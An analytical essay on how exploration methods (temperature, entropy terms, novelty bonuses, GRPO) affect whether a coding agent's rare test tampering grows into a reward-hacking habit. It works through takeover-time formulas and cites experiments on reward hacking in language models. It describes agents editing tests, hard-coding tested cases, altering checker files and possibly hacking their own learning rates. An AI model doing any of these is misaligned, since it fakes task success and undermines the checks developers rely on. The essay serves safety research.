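Filan questioned the human-approval story because a reinforced habit of trying new things could lead even an honest agent to disguised manipulation. Filan compared such an agent to people who read so much about social tricks that they become a little manipulative, even though they like others and don't want to cheat them. Turner wasn't sure that the reading makes people manipulative, and didn't see how the comparison applied to a habit of trying new things.

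Turner answers that experience would narrow the habit to exclude obvious causes of bad value drift, because noticing such drift is unpleasant and the unpleasantness weakens whatever habit led to it. This would explain why Turner is curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime.

Such a mechanism is hard to find in the coding agent. In many methods that train a policy and a value function together, training makes an act less likely only if r + γV(s′) is smaller than V(s). Suppose the value estimate is 0.6 before the agent acts, the reward for tampering is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Training then discourages tampering only if the value estimate afterwards is below −0.44. But no reward in the example is negative, so an accurate value function never gives a negative estimate. An estimate that low would have to come from a penalty that the developers add or from an error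 that further training would tend to correct.

The agent also has to judge the change by its old values. Another commenter in the thread asked whether Turner meant that the agent's earlier, weakened values would resurface and make it think "what have I done?" If the old values have lost their influence, the agent may see nothing wrong. An agent that can predict value drift avoids both difficulties, because it could narrow its curiosity without first experiencing any drift. Turner's answer is therefore more convincing for an agent that already understands value drift than for one that has to learn about it through reward.

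The same commenter pointed out that training should also reinforce competing habits, such as continuing to do what has worked, or trying only things similar to it. It is hard to predict which habit would be strongest. Even the cautious habits may not protect the agent, because a series of small steps can take it far from where it began. A coding agent might read the tests to understand a task, then write a program that handles only the tested cases, and then edit a test that seems too strict, with each step close to the last.

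The commenter also questioned the premise of the whole exchange, that clever exploration depends on the agent's value function, and called it plausible but overconfident. Advanced agents need something better than random action, and the commenter's examples included play, designing experiments and working backwards from a goal. Working backwards follows the agent's values closely because it requires a goal to start from, but play may not. A child who takes a clock apart need not expect the result to be good. The commenter also mentioned pseudo-counts and prediction errors, whose bonuses don't depend on whether the agent approves of what it finds. The premise is therefore right about exploration that an agent plans for a purpose, but not about all clever exploration.

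### Curiosity as a drive and as a means

An agent can also value novelty for its own sake. Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AI to write a curiosity drive into the reward function, as some developers already do for games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Byrnes thinks that even simple animals have such a drive, and that an agent probably needs one to learn well in a complex environment.

This may make the agent more capable, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a curiosity drive "makes misalignment worse, not better". Elsewhere he imagines an AI that cares about his welfare but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, and so is torn about whether to rescue him. Similarly, a curious coding agent might prefer honest repairs to tampering with the tests, but still want to see what happens when it changes them.

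Byrnes thinks developers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once an AI is intelligent enough to seek information for other reasons. People sometimes read a very boring book because it will help them do something they care about, even when they are more curious about almost anything else. A critic objected that an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose while trying to save someone from a burning house. Byrnes replied that the chess program AlphaZero has no built-in drive to protect its queen, but learns when losing it is bad. Similarly, he argued, an AI that is smart and self-aware enough would notice if it were failing to look for useful information, and could correct this.

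Nate Soares makes a related argument in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people call curiosity: behavior that helps in figuring out the world, the drive through which evolution produced this behavior in humans, and the enjoyment of curiosity for its own sake. A capable AI will probably need the behavior, such as noticing surprises and investigating until it understands them, but that doesn't imply it will have the drive or the enjoyment. Soares compares this with survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to reject a plan that involves walking in front of a truck. It can reject the plan because it would then never fetch the coffee.

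Rentschler and Roberts provide some evidence for this view, since their model gathered information without any bonus for doing so. But a commenter on Soares's essay asks how an AI becomes intelligent enough to plan its own curiosity. The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because the drives give a learner extra reward to practice on. The experiment doesn't answer the commenter's question, because the model started from a pretrained language model and learned from random actions, which gave it much of what a curiosity drive gives an agent that starts from nothing.

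The timing is a problem for the honest coding agent, because Byrnes thinks the drive is most necessary early in training, when the agent is least able to foresee how an experience would change it. If developers later remove the bonus from the reward, they stop reinforcing novelty, but the agent may keep its learned preference for novelty until further training changes it.

Another commenter on Soares's essay questions whether every AI needs even the behavior of curiosity. Curiosity helps animals because each one has to learn within one lifetime and can't copy another's experience. AI agents can share everything they learn, and a large population of them may do well with simple random action. Each agent could even stick to one theory of the world until the theory succeeds or fails, while the others learn from the result. An agent in such a population can't protect its values by its own restraint.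 If all the agents share one set of weights, tampering by one copy can change all the others, and so can training on recordings of people who do the same thing.

### Would an agent remove forced exploration?

An agent that explores only for a purpose has reason to object when its developers force it to explore. *Musings on Exploration* discusses this problem for idealized agents that reason about their own choices. In one proposed design, an agent must take an action once it becomes sufficiently certain that it won't, which forces it to take exactly the actions it avoids.

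The rule exists because an agent that is sure it will never do something can hold wildly wrong beliefs about what would happen if it did. Its estimates of what follows an act can also be much less accurate for unlikely acts than for common ones, because the calculation divides by the act's probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the division can multiply a small error by 10,000.

The essay's main objection is that some mistakes are permanent. It argues that no agent should try actions such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own source code with random data out of curiosity. An agent that explores forever in a world with such traps is certain to fall into one. The essay therefore predicts that any agent with forced exploration steps will remove them as it becomes more capable.

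The argument is clearest for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. If an experiment would raise expected reward overall, the plan already includes it. Adding random experiments can lower the expected reward, as AIXI calculates it, but cannot raise it.

But those beliefs may be wrong. AIXI can start with a strong belief that any departure from one sequence of actions leads to hell, and then follow that sequence forever without testing the belief. Forced exploration would make it depart from the sequence. The essay instead recommends that the agent ask a human what to do whenever it suspects a trap, and learn from the answers. It also argues that an agent can usually investigate a danger safely, for instance by studying small nuclear tests instead of a full launch. A commenter replied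 that some traps give no warning. The commenter also noted that calculating the best plan under uncertainty is often intractable, which is why practical algorithms use simpler exploration methods. So a real agent might keep a crude exploration rule because it can't work out a better one.

Another commenter doubted that agents would remove exploration steps, arguing that an agent would keep them if it could recognize that they were useful. The commenter compares these steps to the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. The rule prevents the agent from proving such things, so the forced action never happens, but without the rule the agent could lose its ability to reason about alternatives. The commenter adds that real exploration may turn out to differ from the chicken rule once researchers understand both better.

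Whether the honest coding agent has reason to keep forced exploration depends on what it would learn. Trying an unfamiliar programming method may teach it to write better programs. But if it already knows that tampering would pass the tests and change its aims, being forced to tamper would teach it nothing useful. It would then want to keep exploration for programming methods and remove it for tampering, much as Turner expects experience to narrow the habit of trying new things.

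During ordinary training, the agent can't edit the exploration rule, because the rule is part of the training program. Byrnes warns that a sufficiently capable AI might get around this by hacking into itself, for example to adjust its own learning rates. People have little experience of anything similar, since brain surgery is much harder than changing code.

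## What one visit does to the agent

If a forced step, a high temperature or a novelty bonus makes the honest coding agent tamper, the agent may still prefer honest repairs exactly as before. The visit changes the agent only if tampering earns more reward than the agent normally gets, the training algorithm credits that reward to the tampering, and the updates are large or frequent enough to outweigh the old habit. Even then, the agent may have only picked up a new habit in one kind of task, without acquiring a new aim.

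The tendencies that a reward strengthens may also depend on what led to the act. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. If the person went because it would be fun to see them, the pleasure strengthens that kind of thought, but if they went because pizza is rewarding, it makes them more inclined to act for reward. By this reasoning, an agent that tampers because of a random draw becomes a little more likely to tamper, while one that tampers after working out how to please the tests also becomes more likely to reason that way. Turner later weakened the claim, and now says only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situations. It is therefore uncertain how a new habit becomes a new aim, though it is easier to calculate how fast the habit grows.

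### How long a takeover takes

Let p be the probability of tampering and Δr its advantage in average reward over repairing, here 0.4. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the average change in each action's score:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. With two actions, tampering earns (1 − p)Δr more than this average, so its score rises by η · p · (1 − p) · Δr per step. Repairing earns pΔr less than the average and has probability 1 − p, so its score falls by the same amount.

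If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of tampering, ln(p/(1 − p)), each step therefore raises it by

η · p · (1 − p) · Δr

If each action has its own score, as in the earlier examples, the log-odds rise twice as fast, the same as doubling the learning rate. The calculations below use the single number except where noted.

A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p itself grows by η · p² · (1 − p)² · Δr per step. *Rate or Fate?* has the same squared factor in its simplest model of language-model training. While p is small, this means that 1/p falls by ηΔr per step, and tampering takes over after about 1/(η · p · Δr) steps. For the coding agent, with η = 1, that is 25,000 steps. The exact time until p reaches one half is

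t = [(1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 · ln((1 − p)/p)] / (η · Δr)

which gives 25,043.

| Starting probability of tampering | Steps until it reaches one half | Cases of tampering along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 million | 37 |

The tampering rate takes half of the 25,000 steps to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It rises from 1% to 50% in the last 270 steps, so a developer watching it would see a rate below 1% for about 99% of the time.

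Raising the temperature makes takeover come much sooner if developers both run and train the whole policy at the higher setting. At temperature 2, the agent starts by tampering about once in 100 attempts. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the gradient and also halves how much any change in the scores moves the log-odds, so each visit shifts the log-odds a quarter as much. With 100 times as many visits, takeover comes about 25 times sooner, after roughly 1,000 steps. If developers sample at temperature 2 but reweight each answer to train the temperature-1 policy, the average speed returns to the rate that gives takeover in 25,000 steps, because the reweighting makes each visit count for less.

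The formula assumes that there are only two actions, that every update equals its average, and that nothing else the agent learns affects tampering. Real updates come in jumps. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 0.6, repairs leave the log-odds unchanged on average, and each case of tampering raises them by about 0.4. The agent needs 10,000 attempts on average to tamper for the first time, and tampering takes over after about 30,000 attempts in total.

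### One visit, a brief bonus and a standing push

At this learning rate, the first case of tampering raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. This small increase matters mainly because it makes the next case likely to come sooner. Stronger avoidance lengthens the wait proportionally but, as the table shows, adds few visits to the number required for a takeover.

This is why a brief bonus and a standing entropy term have different effects. Suppose a novelty bonus adds 1 to the reward for the first case of tampering and then disappears. The probability of tampering rises to about 4 in 10,000, and takeover is then about 6,000 steps away, compared with about 17,000 if the agent had tampered once without the bonus. The task reward keeps raising the probability after the bonus has gone. If tampering earned only 0.2, less than a repair, the same bonus would raise its probability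 to about 1.8 in 10,000, and one or two further visits would undo the rise. An act that the task reward does not support therefore needs a lasting bonus, and a count bonus can last for at most (β/c)² visits.

An entropy term never runs out. At τ = 0.1 it adds η · τ · ln((1 − p)/p) · p · (1 − p) to each step. At the start this equals 0.92ηp(1 − p), while the reward adds 0.4ηp(1 − p), so the entropy term pushes the agent toward tampering more than twice as hard as the reward does. With both, tampering takes over in about 8,300 steps instead of 25,000. If tampering earned only 0.2, the entropy term would still hold the probability of tampering at 1.8% for as long as training lasted.

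### Worse alternatives protect the habit

The coding agent can also write broken programs, so the time estimated for two actions is far too short. Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that actions worse than the agent's habit pull down its average reward, which leaves the habitual action better than average. Its score then grows almost at full speed because it has nearly all the probability, while the score of a rare, better action grows only in proportion to its small probability.

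Suppose the agent has a separate score for each of the three actions and starts with a 1% chance of writing a program that earns nothing. As broken programs become rarer, training strengthens repairing at the expense of everything else, including tampering. Mei and Osband's equation puts the lowest probability of tampering at about 1 in 230,000, and tampering takes over only after more than 600,000 steps. With two actions and separate scores, tampering would have taken over after 12,500 steps.

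*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives an example in which three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves toward the second-best action and needs over 7,000 updates to get away from it. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy converges quickly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports a more extreme case, in a tree of 85 situations with four actions in each. The best action starts with a probability of 7% in every situation, yet the policy stays on a plateau for about 7 million updates.

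An agent that still makes ordinary mistakes may thus keep a good habit far longer than the simple formula predicts. This protection is a side effect of softmax, in which each action's probability depends on the scores of all the others. Mei and Osband propose an update that removes the protection by giving little or no weight to actions that turn out worse than average.

### How group comparison magnifies rare successes

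Language-model training often compares several answers to the same prompt. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples G answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which multiplies its update. If answers simply pass or fail and k of them pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

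√((G − k)/k)

One success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the advantage depends only on the counts of successes and failures, so GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as sound reasoning. They also note that GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability hardly reduces this magnification, because the limit doesn't change the advantage.

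Tampering gets the full magnification only when the honest attempts fail. On a task that the agent repairs 60% of the time, about ten answers in 16 pass, and each of them, honest or not, has an advantage of about 0.8. When the agent can't repair the task, a single case of tampering is the only success, and its advantage is five times as large.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a policy with one adjustable number. When k of the G attempts in a group succeed, the group moves that number by √(k(G − k))/G with division by the standard deviation of the rewards, or by k(G − k)/G² without it. For one success in 16, the updates are 0.24 and 0.06. If the agent starts out tampering once in 10,000 attempts and every honest attempt fails, tampering takes over after about 2,600 groups with the division and 10,700 without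 it.

Very large groups would be faster still. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO weights a success by √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. This weight is 100 when p is 1 in 10,000. But in a group of 16 that contains a success, the measured rate is at least 1 in 16, which caps the weight at 3.9. When no honest attempt passes, about 99.8% of groups of this size contain no success, and the agent learns nothing from them.

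Bay and Yearick tested their formulas on 6,000 simulated prompts with groups of eight. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88. The successes stood for correct answers, and developers have good reason to want rare correct answers to spread, but the same arithmetic applies to a rare hack.

The division also weakens the KL penalty on an agent that avoids tampering. With plain pass-or-fail rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(1/β). In Mroueh's analysis, ignoring a tiny constant, GRPO multiplies them by exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), where p is the success rate in the previous round. The square root is never more than one half, so developers need to make β at least twice as large to get the same restraint.

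The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If all 16 answers fail the task and one of them receives a novelty bonus of 0.01, that answer still gets an advantage of √15. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied this amplification in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks, and found that the division alone determined whether a small added reward did catastrophic damage. A bonus with a small coefficient can therefore still have a large effect if developers add it before the division.

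### Measured takeover times

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how takeover time depends on the starting probability. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. The last two columns scale the 11 steps measured for "forgotten" in proportion to 1/p and 1/√p.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories used it | If time grew as 1/p | If time grew as 1/√p |
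|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 55 | 25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 183 | 45 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 275 | 55 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 550 | 78 |

The measured times grow much more slowly than 1/p and closer to 1/√p, as Bay and Yearick's formula predicts for large groups. The data can't establish the exact curve. Every starting rate is a multiple of 1 in 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. Prime Intellect concludes that no rate above zero is safe, but the lowest rate it tested was 16 times the coding agent's, and the model had no aversion to any of these words.

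In another experiment the company varied how hard the visible task was. The hidden word took over after 38 steps when the model had to pass nearly impossible checks, and after 77 when it could improve steadily on seven checks. This fits the calculation for tasks that the agent can't repair. The hidden word also took over quickly on very easy tasks, after 47 and 51 steps, because a model that already has full marks can improve only through the hidden reward.

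The starting rate is a weaker guide in coding tasks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and records when half of the sampled answers first exploited one. A model with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach that point. The time also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and between repeated runs of the same setup. Sampling more answers per problem could shorten this time, probably because rare hacks then turn up sooner.

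Hacks also spread from one problem to another, which the formula leaves out. Deng and colleagues built a simulator in which success on one problem can change behavior on all the others, and it predicted the typical takeover time of new setups to within about 11%. A visit on one task may therefore matter much more than a visit on another. By contrast, the Qwen models in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covered 26 types of exploit, were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that hacking one coding problem did little to make these models hack others. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen models, but each of their environments had a single loophole, which may have made it easier for hacks to spread.

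A measured rate near zero can also hide large differences. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a number puzzle that they could solve honestly or by altering the files that checked it. Only two learned to cheat when reinforcement learning came first. It then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated. The models still cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one ended with a cheating rate above 96%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero throughout.

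### The drug before studying

In the discussion so far, a visit has taught the agent only that tampering brings reward. Peli Grietzer argued in an online comment that a visit also teaches the agent facts that can protect its values. The comment draws on shard theory, the view that an agent's values are many separate learned tendencies, or shards, each active in certain situations.

Grietzer imagines a man who cares a lot about mathematics, studies it every evening and knows little about drugs. Someone gives him ketamine and recommends taking it that evening, and he takes it before he sits down to study. The studying goes terribly, but he has a good time, so the reward strengthens his tendency to take ketamine before studying. He has also learned that ketamine ruins his studying. If he cares enough about mathematics, this knowledge outweighs the strengthened tendency, and he ends up disposed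 against taking ketamine before studying.

Grietzer concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely with little risk of value drift and without elaborate reasoning about its own values. Reinforcement is gradual, so a single rewarded try creates only a weak tendency, which a strong existing value can override. This differs from Byrnes's deliberate incomplete exploration because the man didn't foresee anything. Another commenter made the more general point that when an agent makes predictions, changes in those predictions can outpace reinforcement and alter the situations in which it occurs.

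The outcome depends on which of the two kinds of learning is faster. Suppose the coding agent tampers once and sees that the tests pass while the program is still broken. The reward raises the log-odds of tampering by 0.4. If the agent wants working programs, what it has learned might lower them by 5. The probability of tampering then falls to about 1 in a million, and by the formula a takeover needs about 2.5 million steps instead of 25,000. Heavy exploration undoes most of this effect. If developers run and train the same agent at temperature 2, a takeover needs about 10,000 steps.

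Grietzer also proposed an experiment in which developers reward an agent in a game for jumping high. After some training, they add items that raise or lower how high it can jump, and train it further. Then they introduce green potions, which lower its jumps but multiply its reward by enough that it earns more overall. Grietzer's weak hypothesis is that the agent will try the potions, receive the reinforcement and avoid them afterwards, because it already has a strong tendency to avoid whatever reduces its jumping. Grietzer allowed that the result might instead depend on whether the reinforcement takes hold before the agent discovers what the potions do.

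A second part of the proposal uses red potions, which improve jumping but reduce overall reward. Grietzer expected reinforcement to eventually remove the habit of drinking them, and wondered whether the experience would lead the agent to form some representation of reward. If so, an agent that encountered red potions first might treat green ones more as a reward maximizer would.

Grietzer had not run the experiment when another commenter asked how it had turned out, but hoped to try something similar that year. Nobody appears to have published a result since. A convincing test would have to run well past the point when an agent without such values would start using the potions regularly, because an agent that avoids them after the first few tries might still start later. The test would also need a comparison agent that makes no predictions.

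### When the knowledge does not help

Grietzer's argument fails most clearly for that comparison agent. A purely model-free agent has action probabilities and perhaps a value estimate, but nothing that represents what tampering does to the program, unless its network has learned to predict this internally. Without such predictions, it learns from the visit only that tampering was rewarded.

The argument also requires that the agent can notice the harm. The man in the example notices an evening of bad studying, not a change in his values. If a drug left his studying intact but slowly made him care less about it, he would notice nothing that was bad by his existing values. For the coding agent, the dangerous hacks are the ones that look like working programs. Deng and colleagues ranked their training problems by how strongly hacking on one spread to the others. A sample answer from the top-ranked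 problem returned stored results for a few inputs, and an agent that believed such a program worked would not learn to avoid writing it.

Even an agent that understands the difference may not care about it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that models learn to tell correct answers from answers that the grader merely accepts before they start to hack often, with scores on this ability rising about 40 steps ahead of the hacking. A higher score predicted more and earlier hacking. Grietzer's argument requires this knowledge to come first, but the models that had it hacked anyway. They may have had no strong value that opposed hacking. Early in training no agent has one, and Turner accepts that an AI that hit its reward button by accident at that stage would become more likely to hit it again.

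A visit can change later behavior without any training update. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a hidden way to see the solution and memory that carried over between games. Models often needed several games to find the hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This may be partly because the runs that include a hack are those in which the model was already more inclined to hack. Still, the models remembered that the hack worked, and using it didn't conflict with anything they valued.

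If updates are large, tampering can take over before the agent learns what tampering does. With a learning rate of 10 instead of 1, three cases are enough. Repeated tampering is a slower danger. In a neural network, training also adjusts the value that opposes tampering, so every rewarded case may weaken that value a little. A persistent entropy term or a high temperature keeps producing such cases even after the agent has learned to oppose tampering, so the weakening may continue unless developers discard the cases before the algorithm learns from them.

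## When exploration strengthens avoidance

Random action can also make an agent more cautious. In a dangerous place, an agent that sometimes acts at random loses more reward on average than one that never does, and if its training reflects that loss, it will learn to stay further away. Exploration can also keep an agent from forgetting dangers. Neither effect requires the agent to have good values, but both depend on what the reward function penalizes.

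### Walking near a cliff

The standard example is the cliff-walking task in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step earns −1, except that stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs right beside the cliff.

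The textbook compares two learning methods, both with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. The first, Sarsa, updates its estimate of an action's value using the action it actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In Sarsa, the next action a′ may be random, so the estimates include the reward the agent loses by exploring. The second method, Q-learning, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest estimate available in the next state, so it estimates the return the agent would get if it stopped exploring. Sarsa is called on-policy because it evaluates the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning is called off-policy.

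With four actions, an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each step. This reduces its expected reward by 2.5 points per step, more than the penalty for the step itself. Ten cells of the shortest path lie directly above the cliff, so the agent falls on about 22% of its attempts to walk past it. One row higher, the agent falls only if it randomly moves down twice in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,600 at each step, and the detour adds only two steps.

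Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learned the path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never slips, and earned less reward during training because it kept falling.

Sarsa stays away from the edge only while it takes enough random steps. If ε drops below roughly 0.8%, the expected loss from falls is smaller than the two points lost by taking the detour. Sutton and Barto note that both methods would end up on the edge path if ε gradually fell to zero.

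Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, generalize the idea by looking for the policy that is best given a fixed exploration rule. They show that they can find it by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in a modified environment. With simple changes to existing algorithms, including ones that use neural networks, their agents outperformed versions that did not account for exploration.

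Suppose developers gave the coding agent a reward of −100 for tampering. An agent that learned as Sarsa does would avoid tampering, and might also avoid opening the test file, because a random action there could incur that penalty. Keeping the file closed would protect its honesty but deprive it of information that helps with honest repairs. A policy-gradient agent also learns from the actions it actually takes, but it can instead reduce the risk by acting less randomly while the file is open. An entropy term discourages this by rewarding randomness.

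### Room for error

Because an entropy term rewards the agent for randomness at every step, an agent that plans ahead prefers states where randomness does little harm. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain this by counting viable actions, those after which the agent can still avoid failure forever. In a state with n viable actions, a policy that never risks failure has an entropy of at most ln n. On a grid with four moves, that limit is ln 4, or 1.39, in the open and ln 3, or 1.10, beside a cliff. With an entropy coefficient of τ, such a policy earns at least 0.29τ less entropy reward for each step beside the cliff than the maximum in the open. States that lead to the edge also lose some value.

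In their grid experiments, a larger entropy coefficient made the agent's most likely path longer and moved it further from the cliff. They also trained agents to balance a pendulum, with a reward that drew them toward a lean of 40 degrees and a penalty for leaning more than 90 degrees. Agents trained with larger coefficients kept the pendulum closer to upright. When the researchers added noise to each agent's most likely actions, these agents also withstood much more of it. So this caution, unlike Sarsa's, can remain after developers turn off the agent's randomness, if they kept the entropy term throughout training.

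It also reduces performance. A simulated one-legged robot trained with a larger coefficient withstood more noise but hopped more slowly, and at high coefficients training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) reported a similar effect earlier. Its method is off-policy, like Q-learning, but early in training it penalizes distance from the uniform policy, which is equivalent to an entropy term. On a cliff task where a fall deducted only 5 points, it avoided the cliff even better than a version of Sarsa. Moving beside the cliff incurs a larger penalty because the agent must rule out the downward move, whereas farther away it can step randomly with little harm. Both the penalty and the extra caution fade as training continues.

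To keep failure equally rare, the penalty for it has to grow with the entropy coefficient, τ. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three safe actions that earn 0 and a ruinous one that earns −1. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the ruinous action about once in 66,000 attempts, but at τ = 1 it does so 11% of the time. To restore the original rate, developers would have to make the penalty ten times larger. Massiani and colleagues prove that for any fixed coefficient, a large enough penalty makes ruinous actions as rare as developers like, though never impossible. They also show that a high enough coefficient overcomes any fixed penalty.

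Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove a more general guarantee in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. When an adversary can change the environment within certain limits, training with an entropy term maximizes a lower bound on the agent's worst-case performance. These limits widen as the policy's entropy grows. But to perform well on a given reward in a changed environment, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic version of that reward, and the protection requires a fairly large entropy coefficient.

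In one of their experiments, agents had to cross an area with some heavily penalized regions. The agent trained with an entropy term acted almost predictably while passing these regions and more randomly afterwards. When the researchers added a new obstacle, this agent often found a way around it, while an agent trained on reward alone always hit it. Adding random noise to the second agent's actions could get it past the obstacle, but only by sending it into the penalized regions.

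### When freedom misleads

A state where many actions have the same value can still be unsafe, because those actions may all be equally bad. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one, and the agent then picks again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

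The right choice is the good state, followed by a number near zero. But an entropy term also counts how much freedom each state allows. With a coefficient of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the values at the start are

good state: 0.99 · ln(0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.603

bad state: 0.99 · ln(2 · e⁻¹) ≈ −0.304

The agent therefore prefers the bad state, where it can choose freely because its actions make no difference. When the researchers trained agents on this problem, soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm with an entropy term, learned to enter the bad state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), without an entropy term, learned to enter the good one.

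More training would not correct SAC's choice, because that choice is optimal under the objective with the entropy term. The good state earns 2 more in reward but allows only a tenth of the range of actions, which lowers its entropy bonus by τ · ln 10, or about 2.3τ. Reducing the entropy coefficient τ below about 0.87 would therefore reverse the preference.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. In one situation, the vehicle was about to leave its path, and only a narrow range of braking and steering actions would bring it back. PPO chose actions in that range, but SAC steered further away, toward states where its policy was more random. Changing SAC to ignore the entropy term wherever it greatly distorted the estimated values mostly corrected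 such mistakes in the vehicle and drone tasks.

SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including one where PPO got stuck in front of a wall the agent had to get around. An entropy term therefore helps when the agent has to leave a mediocre habit, but hurts when success requires a series of precise actions. Its effect on avoidance depends on how heavily the reward penalizes failure compared with how much freedom failure allows.

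### Dangers that the agent forgets

An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting evidence about it. This does no harm if the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, but in a neural network, training on safe states can change the estimates for dangerous ones.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. In their simple game Adventure Seeker, an agent moves left or right on a hill. It earns more for standing higher but falls off if it goes past the top. The agent quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it began to move right wherever it stood, and fell again. A DQN balancing a pole on a cart also kept making fatal mistakes at a constant rate.

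Larger penalties don't solve the problem. A DQN learns from a store of recent experience, and once that store no longer contains any falls, the penalty for falling no longer affects training. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often than other experiences, which did not help.

Exploration can provide reminders, but only by causing more accidents, and these may be too rare to maintain avoidance. Suppose an agent stores its last million steps and falls once every 100,000 steps. It then has about ten falls in storage, and if each update uses 32 stored steps, only about one update in 3,100 includes a fall. The agents in these experiments explored epsilon-greedily and still forgot. The experiments are therefore good evidence that avoidance can decay without reminders, but not that ordinary exploration supplies enough of them.

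Lipton and colleagues' solution was to give the agent a second network, F, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The agent then updates its value estimates toward

r + max Q(s′, b) − λ · F(s′)

where the maximum is over the next actions b, and λ sets the strength of the "intrinsic fear". This is roughly the opposite of a novelty bonus: it subtracts value near known dangers instead of adding value in unfamiliar places.

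In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear network eventually stopped falling. On the pole-balancing task, a fear network trained to give only five steps' warning sometimes gave it too late, so the researchers extended the window to 20 steps. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, the fear network raised the score. It also reduced the number of deaths in Asteroids, but left the death rate about the same in Seaquest.

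Fear need not reduce performance much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction δ of its time near danger, a perfectly accurate fear network provably lowers the average reward by at most λδ. But someone has to identify the catastrophes, at least after they happen.

A coding agent that learned from early penalties not to tamper could forget that lesson in the same way while training on other tasks. Occasional random tampering would then help preserve its honesty, as long as the tampering still led to a penalty.

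### When the reward favors the avoided act

Random action, entropy terms and reminders strengthen avoidance only if the training reward is lower in the avoided state. An agent that steps off the cliff loses 100 points, the pendulum incurs a penalty when it leans too far, and the player who falls off the hill earns nothing more. In the original coding example, however, tampering earns 0.4 more on average than an honest repair, so all three effects work against honesty.

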